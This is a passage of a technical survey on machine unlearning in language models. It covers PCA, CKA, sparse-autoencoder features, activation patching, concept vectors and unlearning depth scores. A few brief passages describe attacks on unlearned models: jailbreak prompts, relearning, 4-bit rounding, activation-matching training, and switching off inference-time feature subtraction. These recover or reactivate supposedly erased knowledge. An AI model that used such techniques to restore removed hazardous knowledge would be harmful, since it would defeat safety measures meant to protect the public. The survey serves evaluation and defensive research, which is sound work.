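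Two of the measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called principal components. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the first components of the original and changed models. Xu and colleagues interpret −1 as a reversal, but a component's sign is arbitrary, so −1 can also mean no change. The measure can also jump when the two largest variances are nearly equal, because a tiny change may swap the first two components.

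PCA shift measures how far a layer's average activation has moved along the original model's first two components. If it has moved by a_i along the first and b_i along the second in layer i, then for L layers

mean PCA distance = (1/L) Σ_i √(a_i² + b_i²)

The third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs a layer treats as similar. After subtracting the average activation, let K_ij be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j in the original model, and K′_ij the same in the changed model. Then

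CKA = Σ_ij K_ij K′_ij / √( Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij K′_ij² )

Suppose a layer has two neurons and researchers record it on four questions. A and B are about a forgotten author, and C and D are about other things:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (0, −1)

Each question has a product of 1 with itself, −1 with its partner, and 0 with the other two. The eight nonzero products give Σ K² = 8. If unlearning swaps the two neurons and doubles their activations, every product is multiplied by 4 and CKA is exactly 1, which is useful because neuron order doesn't matter. If unlearning moves both A and B to (0, 0), so the layer no longer distinguishes them, only the four products for C and D remain, and CKA is 4/√(8 × 4), or 0.71.

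Now let C and D be (0, 10) and (0, −10). Removing the difference between A and B as before gives a CKA of 40,000/√(40,004 × 40,000), or 0.99995, even though the layer no longer separates the two questions about the author. A value near 1 therefore shows that the largest differences between inputs have survived, but a narrow set of facts may still have disappeared.

The fourth measure is the Fisher information of each weight, which SSD also uses to choose weights. Xu and colleagues plot its distribution over all the weights. If the distribution shifts toward zero, small changes to the weights affect the predictions less than before.

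### Reversible and irreversible damage

Xu and colleagues mainly tested GA, NPO and random labels, with and without terms to protect the retain set. They had Yi-6B forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. The model received a single forget request in some runs and up to 100 in a row in others, with each round of unlearning starting from the result of the last.

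Unlearning outcomes can be classified by whether they are catastrophic and whether they are reversible. Unlearning is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and irreversible if brief relearning doesn't restore performance on the forget set. The ideal outcome is irreversible and non-catastrophic, meaning that the model permanently loses the targeted material and performs as well as before on everything else.

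A single unlearning request caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. On Yi-6B, gradient ascent (GA) lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 in all layers, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy.

After 100 unlearning requests, the learning rate determined the outcome. The table shows results for Yi-6B after unlearning and again after relearning on the whole forget set. The membership score is the min-k% AUC.

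| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.9 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| GA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 | 23.2, then 68.0 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 50, then 82.7 | 52.3, then 65.5 | 50.6, then 68.0 |
| Random labels | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1, then 80.8 | 0.4, then 65.3 | 63.6, then 70.4 |
| GA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 | 26.1, then 74.5 |
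| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.8, then 57.0 | 37.9, then 45.6 | 60.1, then 70.0 |
| Random labels | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0, then 4.3 | 0.0, then 2.8 | 65.1, then 69.5 |

At the lower rate, GA and random labels made the model almost useless, but relearning repaired it completely. At the higher rate, the damage was permanent. NPO did less damage at both rates, as expected given that its loss produces shrinking updates, but after 100 requests at the higher rate the model still lost accuracy that relearning didn't restore. With RMU at the higher rate, accuracy fell to 2.3% on the forget set and 5.1% on the retain set, then recovered to 45.5% and 56.8% after relearning.

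Internal measures can distinguish between models with the same forget accuracy. GA left forget accuracy at 0% with learning rates of both 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the mean PCA distance was about 32 at the lower rate and 133 at the higher one, and only the model trained at the lower rate recovered. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest using the distance as a warning before relearning, as long as the test procedure stays the same.

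That condition matters because the distance has no common scale. On Qwen3-14B, GA moved the activations by 40 units, and forget accuracy recovered fully after relearning, to 77.0%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO at a high rate moved them by only 1.3 units, and forget accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. GA at a lower rate moved that model's activations twice as far, and forget accuracy recovered to 77.2%. Dividing the distance by the typical size of the activations might make it easier to compare across models, but it wouldn't explain why Llama recovered more after the larger shift.

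#### How much of the recovery is memory

Xu and colleagues did not use a retrained model as a control, so some of the recovery on which they based the label "reversible" may be new learning. After relearning, several models were more accurate on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen the relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the models had just trained on the forget set again. Giving the original model the same extra training would show which explanation is right.

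They also varied the relearning data for the GA model whose accuracy had fallen to 0%. Relearning on as much text as the forget set contained raised accuracy to 79.2% when the text was the forget set itself, 75.9% when it came from the retain set and 65.7% when it was unrelated. The recovery with unrelated text may not show that memory of the forgotten passages survived, even though that text couldn't have taught them. The model had probably lost its general grasp of language too, since GA at a slightly lower rate left retain accuracy at 6%. Repairing that ability would raise accuracy on any abstract or piece of code, whether or not the model remembered it.

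Attempts to recover the material with little or no change to the weights left accuracy below 0.1%. These attempts used paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five examples from the forget set, and rounding the weights to 4 bits. A short round of training brought accuracy back, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the material was gone.

Xu and colleagues found one case close to the ideal, using a version of GradDiff that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, forget accuracy was 37.8% and retain accuracy was 55.9%. Training on retain data then raised them only to 46.9% and 58.3%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because the relearning data excluded the forget set, which made the test easier to pass, and the model had already lost almost ten points of accuracy on the retain set.

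#### A membership score from a ruined model

GA at the higher learning rate also shows that a membership score can be misleading. After relearning, the model got only 2.1% of the forget set right. Yet its membership score was 74.5, compared with 70.8 for the original model, which taken alone would suggest that it remembered its training data better than the original did.

The score compares forget-set texts with retain-set texts, so it depends only on which of them the model predicts better. In the original model, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step) was 3.8 on the forget set and 7.8 on the retain set. In the ruined model after relearning, it was about 137,000 and 758,000. Both are worse than random guessing over its 64,000-token vocabulary, but the model still predicts the forget set better. Xu and colleagues explain that relearning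 raises probabilities on the forget set faster than on other text, which widens the gap without restoring any usable knowledge.

#### Why small changes can look catastrophic

To explain the two outcomes, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as adding a change E_i to each layer's weights W_i. The change in the network's output is then a sum of terms that contain one E_i, two, and so on. When the changes are small, the terms with a single E_i dominate.

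A toy network with 30 layers, each multiplying its input by 1, shows how the size of weight changes affects the output. Raising every weight by 0.01 multiplies the output by 1.01³⁰, or 1.35, close to the 1.30 predicted by adding up the 30 separate changes. Raising every weight by 0.1 multiplies the output by 17.4, but the same addition predicts only 4. Changes spread over many layers can therefore push activations much further than any one of them would.

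A small change near the output can also destroy accuracy while barely changing the activations in earlier layers. If the right token's score is only 0.1 above the next-highest score, a shift of 0.2 in the other token's favor is enough to make the model's answer wrong.

The argument explains why a large change does more damage, but not why training can't undo the damage. In the toy network, lowering every weight by 0.1 restores the original exactly. "Irreversible" here means only that one short round of relearning didn't undo the damage. The formulas linking weight changes to PCA similarity and CKA only limit how far those measures can fall, so a large weight change need not lower them much.

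### Dominant and minor directions

The principal components that vary most are also the ones that relearning restores first. Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning moves activations mostly along these dominant components, went on to measure how much of that movement relearning reverses. Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and v_k the kth principal component. Then

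recovery ratio_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Suppose unlearning lowers the activation along the first component from 10 to 4, and relearning raises it to 9.5. The recovery ratio is 5.5/6, or 92%. If a minor component goes from 1.0 to 0.4 and then back only to 0.5, its ratio is 17%.

Xiao and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from WMDP's cybersecurity section. They unlearned the whole forget set, relearned 80% of it and tested on the other 20%, which they chose to share as little information as possible with the rest. The recovery ratio was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. This held for GA, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. The low ratios are less reliable because unlearning barely moved the minor components. Calculating them means dividing by a very small number, which makes them sensitive to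 noise.

They also derive a formula for the pattern. If σ_k² is the variance of the activations along component k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant, then

recovery ratio_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

When a dominant component has recovered by 95%, c σ_k² T is about 3. A component with one-hundredth of the variance has then recovered by only 3% and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%. The reasoning is that relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, so gradients from different examples consistently point the same way along those directions, while they tend to cancel along minor ones.

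The derivation assumes that activations change linearly with the weights and that a training step on one input moves the activations of all inputs about equally. It also treats RMU's target as small noise, although RMU's constant c can make the target large. The formula is therefore better read as a reason to expect the pattern than as a prediction of its exact size.

This result also limits what Xu and colleagues' PCA distance can show. That distance uses only the first two components, which are among the first to recover, so it can return to nearly zero after relearning even if all the other components remain changed.

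#### Unlearning along minor components

If changes along minor components last longer, a method could target them directly. Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant part of the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the rest. They subtract the direction of the average activation and up to 31 principal components. They also combine this with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%.

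| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With minor components only | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and minor components | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| With CIR and SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

Changing the loss alone helped little, and CIR accounted for most of the improvement. Both avoid the dominant directions, which fits the idea that those directions are the weak point. But SAM, which doesn't use principal components, did slightly better in the same role on these questions. The minor-component method beat SAM by five to six points on the biology questions and on a set of historical dates.

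The best evidence for the explanation is a control in which Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from further down the list, or 32 at random, instead of the top 32. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone, compared with 31.6% for the top 32. The choice of directions therefore matters, not just the number removed.

Another comparison used two models that scored almost the same after unlearning, at 23.6% and 23.9%. After relearning, the model trained without the new loss scored 38.9% and the model trained with it scored 32.6%. The model trained with the new loss had also taken about twice as many unlearning steps, which may explain part of its advantage.

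The minor-component method also resisted an attack that trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. On the cybersecurity questions, this attack raised GA's accuracy from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's, but raised the accuracy of CIR combined with minor components only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

### What sparse-autoencoder features show

Principal components rarely correspond to anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find directions that do. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number is the strength of one feature, and many features respond to a recognizable kind of input.

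Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used features that respond to whether a model knows a name. Following earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, they scored each feature by

share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of famous people and 10% of invented ones scores 0.8 and counts as "known". A feature with the reverse pattern scores −0.8 and counts as "unknown". For a forgotten person's name, a retrained model should show few "known" features and many "unknown" ones.

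The test used Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and 20 real people, and unlearning continued until the model answered no questions about them or had trained for 200 epochs. Three versions of GA partly suppressed the "known" features but did not raise the "unknown" ones. On this evidence, GA makes a person look less familiar to the model but not unfamiliar, so the representation of the name matches neither that of a known person nor that of an unknown one.

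They also measured the attribute rate, which estimates how much information about a person is present when the model reaches the end of the person's name. They converted the activation at that point into a ranking of tokens and counted how many of the top 50 came from texts about the person. For Stephen King, these tokens might include "horror" or "novel". All three versions of GA left the rate almost unchanged in every layer, even though the models had stopped answering.

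In the models measured here, GA was used to suppress the associations as far as possible without regard to utility, so the results don't describe models that anyone would use. They are more striking for that reason, because even extreme suppression left the associations readable. Determining whether the model would use those associations to answer a question requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

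Yamashita and colleagues' own method trains the model to lower the "known" features and raise the "unknown" ones at the last token of the name. It did so, but this is weak evidence of unlearning because the method optimizes the same features they use to judge it. The attribute rate, a more independent check, fell substantially in the middle and later layers. To compare usable models, they stopped each method before accuracy on other people's facts had dropped by more than 10%. Their method reduced accuracy on the forgotten people from 81.1% to 46.8%, compared with 65.5% for the best version of GA and 56.9% for the best version of RMU.

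#### Features too small to find

A general feature such as "known person" affects thousands of names, so an autoencoder has good reason to learn it. The facts about one person are much harder to find. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain why with a simple model of the training loss. If the activations are a sum of unrelated components, the loss is

Σ_j E_j (1 − C_j)

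where E_j is the energy of component j (the average of its squared length) and C_j is the fraction of that energy the autoencoder captures. Suppose shared background has an energy of 329 and a forget target has an energy of 1. Capturing another 1% of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing the whole target lowers it by only 1. Training therefore favors the background, and the target may never get a feature of its own.

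The figure of 329 comes from measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The three strongest directions in the activations for background text were removed from the activations for TOFU's forgotten authors. These background directions had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions that remained. The remaining activations still included plenty that the forgotten authors share with other text, so the ratio for the specific facts is probably higher.

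PCA and CKA have the same weakness, as the example with four questions showed. All these tools give the most weight to whatever varies most, so not finding a forgotten author in a model's principal components or autoencoder features is weak evidence that the information about that author is gone. A high CKA is also weak evidence that the information remains.

Zehavi and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training to find narrow targets. They wrote each author's facts in many different forms, then rewarded the autoencoder for giving similar features to different texts about the same author and different features to text from the retain set. They scored each feature by dividing the strength of its response to the author by the strength of its response to the background. The top features averaged 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder and 24.5 with theirs.

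To unlearn an author, the method subtracts the chosen features from the activations whenever they appear. On TOFU, this preserved much more utility than the same procedure with an ordinary autoencoder, and it was competitive with GradDiff and RMU on three small language models. The result also shows that a narrow target can have identifiable directions in a layer even when standard tools miss them. But the subtraction happens while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the model can switch it off and restore the original.

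## Locating the change by swapping activations and tracing circuits

Researchers change an unlearned model's activations and observe how its output changes to test whether the model would still use the facts that its activations encode.

### Patching one fact

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it using the location of the Eiffel Tower:

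1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It continues with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum text again, but replace the activations of one component, such as the MLP in one layer, with those saved in step 1.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component's activations were enough to change the answer. Repeating step 3 for every component gives a map of the components that matter for this fact. To measure the effect, let d be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Then

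effect = (d_patched − d_Colosseum) / (d_Eiffel − d_Colosseum)

If d is 5 in the Eiffel Tower run, −5 in the Colosseum run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 7/10, or 0.7.

Unlike patching, a linear probe can't show that a component affects the model's output. Suppose one neuron encodes the city perfectly, but the next layer's weight on that neuron is zero. A probe will find the city there, but patching the neuron will have no effect because the model never uses it. A patch changes one component and leaves the input and weights alone, so any change in the output must come from that component.

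However, the size of a component's effect does not measure how much of the fact it carries. If two components each carry a copy of the fact and either is enough to produce "Paris", both will have an effect of 1. Removing only one of them from the Eiffel Tower run would not change the answer, because the other would still produce it.

#### Unusual activations and the choice of score

Many studies add random noise to the vectors for the words "Eiffel Tower" instead of swapping in a second landmark, then restore one component at a time. The layers above the noise receive inputs unlike anything from training and may stop working normally. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead, using 145 pairs of facts, the peak almost disappeared. They also found an attention head in the smaller GPT-2 that normally helps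 by marking repeated names. Under noise, the head largely stopped doing so, and patching then made it look harmful.

They recommend swapping subjects instead of adding noise, because both inputs are then ordinary text, but they don't conclude that results from noise are false. They also prefer the difference in raw scores to the probability of the right answer. If the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero, a component that suppresses "Paris" can hardly lower it further, so the test may miss that component.

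Studies of unlearning often copy activations between two models rather than between two prompts. Both models process the same text, and activations from one, the donor, replace those in the other, the recipient. This works because the models usually start from the same network, so a given activation tends to have a similar role in both. Unlearning can weaken that correspondence. RMU, for example, deliberately pushes activations toward values they don't normally take, so copying them may disrupt the recipient for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested.

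### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

The MLP in a transformer layer can hide a fact in two ways. Its first set of weights turns the input into coefficients m₁, …, m_n, and its second set consists of value vectors v₁, …, v_n. The output is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

The value vectors are weights, while the coefficients are activations and change with the text. A widely held view is that the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which ones the model uses. Unlearning could therefore erase a value vector or just keep its coefficient low. It could also change what attention fetches from earlier words.

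Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities separately. They used GradDiff, and the preference method DPO from which NPO derives, to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They then put back the original model's coefficients, value vectors or attention outputs, five neighboring layers at a time. Their recovery score is

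recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference between the model's raw token scores and the original model's, over the next 30 tokens of its answers. If restoring a part reduces the error from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75.

| Part restored | Highest recovery | Highest recovery with the other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
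| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients | 0.8 or more, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more, in the last three layers |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 | – |

The last column comes from a stricter version of the test. Restoring attention in one layer changes the input to later MLPs, which changes their coefficients. When Hong and colleagues prevented this, most of attention's effect disappeared. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the MLP coefficients in the last layers.

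Restoring the original value vectors made no difference, which is strong evidence that unlearning didn't work by changing them, at least within any five layers. The result for coefficients is harder to interpret. The last layers feed almost directly into the token scores, and the restored coefficients come from a model that has just retrieved the answer, so copying them may simply supply the answer. The experiment therefore shows where the effect of unlearning reaches the output, but the weight changes behind it could be in earlier layers. Restoring the weights that compute the coefficients, layer by layer, would help locate those changes.

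This experiment did not include methods that act on activations, such as RMU. Its conclusions apply to two output-level methods that leave most weights nearly unchanged.

### Knowledge traces in the weights

If value vectors store facts, researchers can also inspect them directly. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) multiplied each vector by the model's output weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A minority of vectors had top-scoring tokens with a clear theme, and the researchers call these concept vectors. One concept vector's top tokens included "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

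Each of their two models, again LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, has 352,256 value vectors. The researchers discarded the least promising 30% in every layer, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and checked the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to one vector at a time and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that vector's concept but not about five other concepts. This left 105 concept vectors in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo, all in middle and upper layers.

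Unlearning barely changed the concept vectors. After GA, GradDiff, DPO or NPO on LLaMA, the cosine similarity between a concept vector and its original averaged 0.999. The overlap between their top tokens (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list) was between 0.983 and 0.988. Hong and colleagues also tested RMU and MEMIT, a method that edits selected weights, and report that existing methods in general suppress the concepts without erasing these vectors. For RMU, this is partly because it usually updates only three layers, so a concept vector in any other layer can't change.

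The models' answers did change. For GA, GradDiff and DPO, ROUGE-L similarity to the original model's answers fell to between 0.35 and 0.38 on questions about the forgotten concept and to between 0.38 and 0.46 on unrelated questions. These methods therefore changed answers almost as much on subjects they were meant to leave alone.

An intact concept vector doesn't prove that the model still has all the knowledge, because one vector usually carries only part of it and may also serve other concepts. Hong and colleagues treat changing the vector as a minimum requirement for real erasure. They support this with tests in which successful jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's restrictions, made the concept vectors more active again. This suggests that the unlearned model could still use them.

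Damaging the vectors directly, an approach called Needle, worked better than the usual methods. The project's website, *ConceptVectors Benchmark*, reports that Needle removes the associated knowledge and makes jailbreaks much less successful. But the researchers had kept only vectors whose damage changed the model's answers, so some of this success follows from how they chose the test cases. The collection would not include a concept spread over hundreds of vectors.

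### The unlearning depth score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) introduces the unlearning depth score, which is computed by patching activations between models. The score runs from 0, when the knowledge is fully intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in a retrained model. The original model always receives the patched activations.

For each TOFU answer, they pick out the words that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction" in a sentence about an author's genre. They give the model the whole sentence and record the log-probability of each of these tokens, given the correct words before it. Patching then takes place in two stages:

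1. At one layer, replace the original model's activations with the retrained model's, at the positions where the model predicts the fact. The average drop in log-probability is Δ_ret. A large drop means that the original model's activations at that layer carry something the retrained model lacks. Repeat this for every layer and keep those where Δ_ret is above 0.05.
2. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, which gives Δ_unl.

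If unlearning removed the fact, the unlearned model's activations should do as much damage as the retrained model's, so Δ_unl should be close to Δ_ret. If the fact is still there, the original model can continue as usual, and Δ_unl should be near zero. The score for one answer is

score = Σ_l Δ_ret(l) · clip(Δ_unl(l) / Δ_ret(l)) / Σ_l Δ_ret(l)

where the sums run over the layers kept in stage 1, and "clip" replaces negative ratios with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. The model's score is the average over all answers.

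Here are the values for "historical fiction" at every second layer of a model unlearned with IdkDPO, which uses DPO to make a refusal more likely than the right answer:

| Layer | Δ_ret | Δ_unl | Ratio after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

For these five layers, the numerator is 0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436 = 0.862 and the denominator is 4.249, which gives a score of 0.20. With all the layers, the score is 0.209, so about four-fifths of the fact remains usable.

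The logit lens, a simpler tool, gives a very different result. It applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier layer's activations to see which token is already most likely. A version of the score based on the logit lens is 0.801 for the same answer, which would suggest that unlearning had mostly worked. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the output layer couldn't decode but the original model's remaining layers could still process.

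#### How it compares with other scores

To check the scale, they scored models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. On Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. The last is 1 by definition, but the other two show that the score rises roughly in proportion to the share of the forget set left out of training.

They then compared it with 19 other metrics on 150 unlearned models from eight methods, using an extended version of the tests that Dorna and colleagues designed. In this version, a metric loses points if its value rises or falls when the weights are rounded, or if relearning changes it by a different amount than in the retrained model.

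| Metric | Separates models with and without the facts | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning depth score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The depth score has an advantage over output metrics such as extraction strength, because it uses a retrained model as a reference. But the logit lens and CKA versions used the same reference and performed worse, so the patching itself seems to help. The score may also be useful without a retrained model. Skipping stage 1 and averaging Δ_unl alone gave almost the same ranking of the 150 models (rank correlation 0.994), although the scores then have no fixed scale.

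#### How it ranks the methods

Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each method without using the depth score. They then ranked the methods by forgetting, utility and privacy, measuring privacy by either a membership score alone or that score combined with the depth score. The membership score is 1 if membership-inference attacks do exactly as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one.

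| Method | Depth score | Membership score | Rank without depth | Rank with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 | 1 | 1 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 | 3 | 2 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 | 2 | 3 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 | 0.757 | 4 | 4 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | 0.789 | 5 | 5 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 | 6 | 6 |
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 | 7 | 7 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 | 0.000 | 8 | 8 |

IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know". UNDIAL lowers the correct token's score in the original model's outputs and trains the model to match the adjusted outputs.

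Adding the depth score hardly changes the ranking, even though the depth and membership scores agree only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.24. UNDIAL would rank first and NPO sixth on depth alone. UNDIAL's high depth score might reflect deep erasure or activations that have moved too far. Clipping gives a ratio of 1 in both cases, so the score can't detect excessive forgetting. The same problem affects RMU, since a random activation can damage the recipient's prediction even if the unlearned model still contains the fact in another form.

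The original model, which receives the patch, also still contains the fact. A patch replaces activations only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, so after an early patch the model can still attend to the author's name and retrieve the fact again. This probably explains why Δ_ret is so small in early layers, and these small values mean that the score depends mostly on later layers. In the example above, the last layer has 40% of the total weight of the five layers shown, and patching it is almost the same as testing the output.

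In one IdkNLL model, the depth score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and therefore changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that refusal training acts on the first word of an answer, which is where "Yes" appears. For the other questions, the test supplies an opening such as "The author's full name is", and training the model to refuse does little to change what follows.

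### Where a fact is formed

The Eiffel Tower experiment is also ambiguous because its recipient already stores the fact. The patch may carry the answer "Paris", or only the identity of the tower, which later layers then use to look up the city. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) avoided this by using the retrained model as the recipient. That model never learned the fact, so if it produces the right answer, the donor's activations must have supplied it.

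The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU's 5% forget set. On its own, the retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, many of which are ordinary words. When its activations at the current position in one layer were replaced with the original model's, it could predict 100%.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because a patch in the last layer leaves the recipient almost nothing to do except convert the activations into token scores. The more informative result is how early the patch begins to work. Kim and colleagues define a boundary for each token:

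boundary = the earliest layer ℓ such that a patch at ℓ, and at every layer after ℓ, makes the retrained model predict the right token

If patches in a six-layer model succeed at layers 2, 4, 5 and 6 but fail at 1 and 3, the boundary is layer 4. The model forms the answer in the layers up to the boundary, and the remaining layers only read it out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retrained model couldn't predict by itself.

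The goal of unlearning is to match a retrained model, which can read out a fact but can't form it. A good method should therefore stop the unlearned model from forming the fact and leave the readout layers alone. The methods that Hong and colleagues studied in 2024 may have acted in the wrong place, if their effect really comes from the last layers. Methods vary a great deal in which layers they change. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) describes RMU and ELM, another unlearning method, as editing only three or four layers, while SimNPO's changes extend deeper into the network.

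#### Unlearning at the boundary

The unlearning method TULIP applies the criterion token by token. It can't use a retrained model, so it estimates the boundary with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the right token stays on top. At that layer it minimizes

cos²(h, w_t)

where h is the normalized activation vector and w_t is the output layer's weight vector for the right token. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. A retain term keeps the activations for other text close to the original in every layer.

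On the 5% forget set, TULIP's forget quality averaged 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next-best method and 0.24 for NPO. Some of the TULIP model's wrong answers matched the retrained model's. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi (Hina Ameen in the dataset), both models answered "Anaya Jehangir", while NPO's model wrote "HinaAmeen".

The choice of layer seems to matter by itself. When Kim and colleagues applied NPO's loss at each token's estimated boundary instead of at the output, utility rose from 0.86 to 0.94 and forget quality from 0.39 to 0.55. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 with almost no change in utility. These comparisons come from single runs, and forget quality is a p-value, which exaggerates some differences. LUNAR, which steers activations toward a refusal, did better than TULIP with the 10% forget set on a 3B model, scoring 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16.

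TULIP's loss also removes only what the logit lens can read. As the "historical fiction" example showed, later layers can still produce an answer from activations in which the logit lens shows no sign of it. TULIP's forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30 when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits. They suspect this happens because the change is confined to a single direction. Copying activations from a TULIP model into the retrained model would test more directly whether the fact remains. If the retrained model then named Hina Ameen, the TULIP model would still be producing the fact internally.

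### Routes through the computation

Patching one component changes what every later component receives from it, so the result can combine several effects. Suppose component A feeds B and C, with B = A and C = −A, and the output is 2B + C. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Path patching changes what A sends along one connection at a time. Changing only what B receives raises the output by 2, and changing only what C receives lowers it by 1. This is possible in a transformer because each component adds its result to a shared vector, so researchers can replace one component's contribution to the input of a single later component.

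A circuit is a set of such connections that together produce a behavior. A path in a circuit is a route that information takes through a single network. In work on mode connectivity, "path" instead means a path through weight space, which passes through many networks with different weights.

Finding a complete circuit is difficult. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda patched its attention heads one at a time and measured the difference in raw scores, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Using noise instead of swapped names changed which of the other heads they found. They conclude that recovering the whole circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual work.

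#### Estimating circuits with gradients

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, needed a circuit for every example in a forget set. Testing every connection by hand would take far too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a connection from component u to component v as

(change in u's activation) × (gradient of the output score with respect to v's activation)

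The change is the difference between the normal activation and one from an altered input, or zero if there is no suitable altered input.

A single gradient can miss important connections. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If x falls from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. A refined version averages the gradient between the normal input and the altered one. Here the gradient is 1 over the last third of the path, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in x, −3, gives the correct −1.

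#### Scoring difficulty

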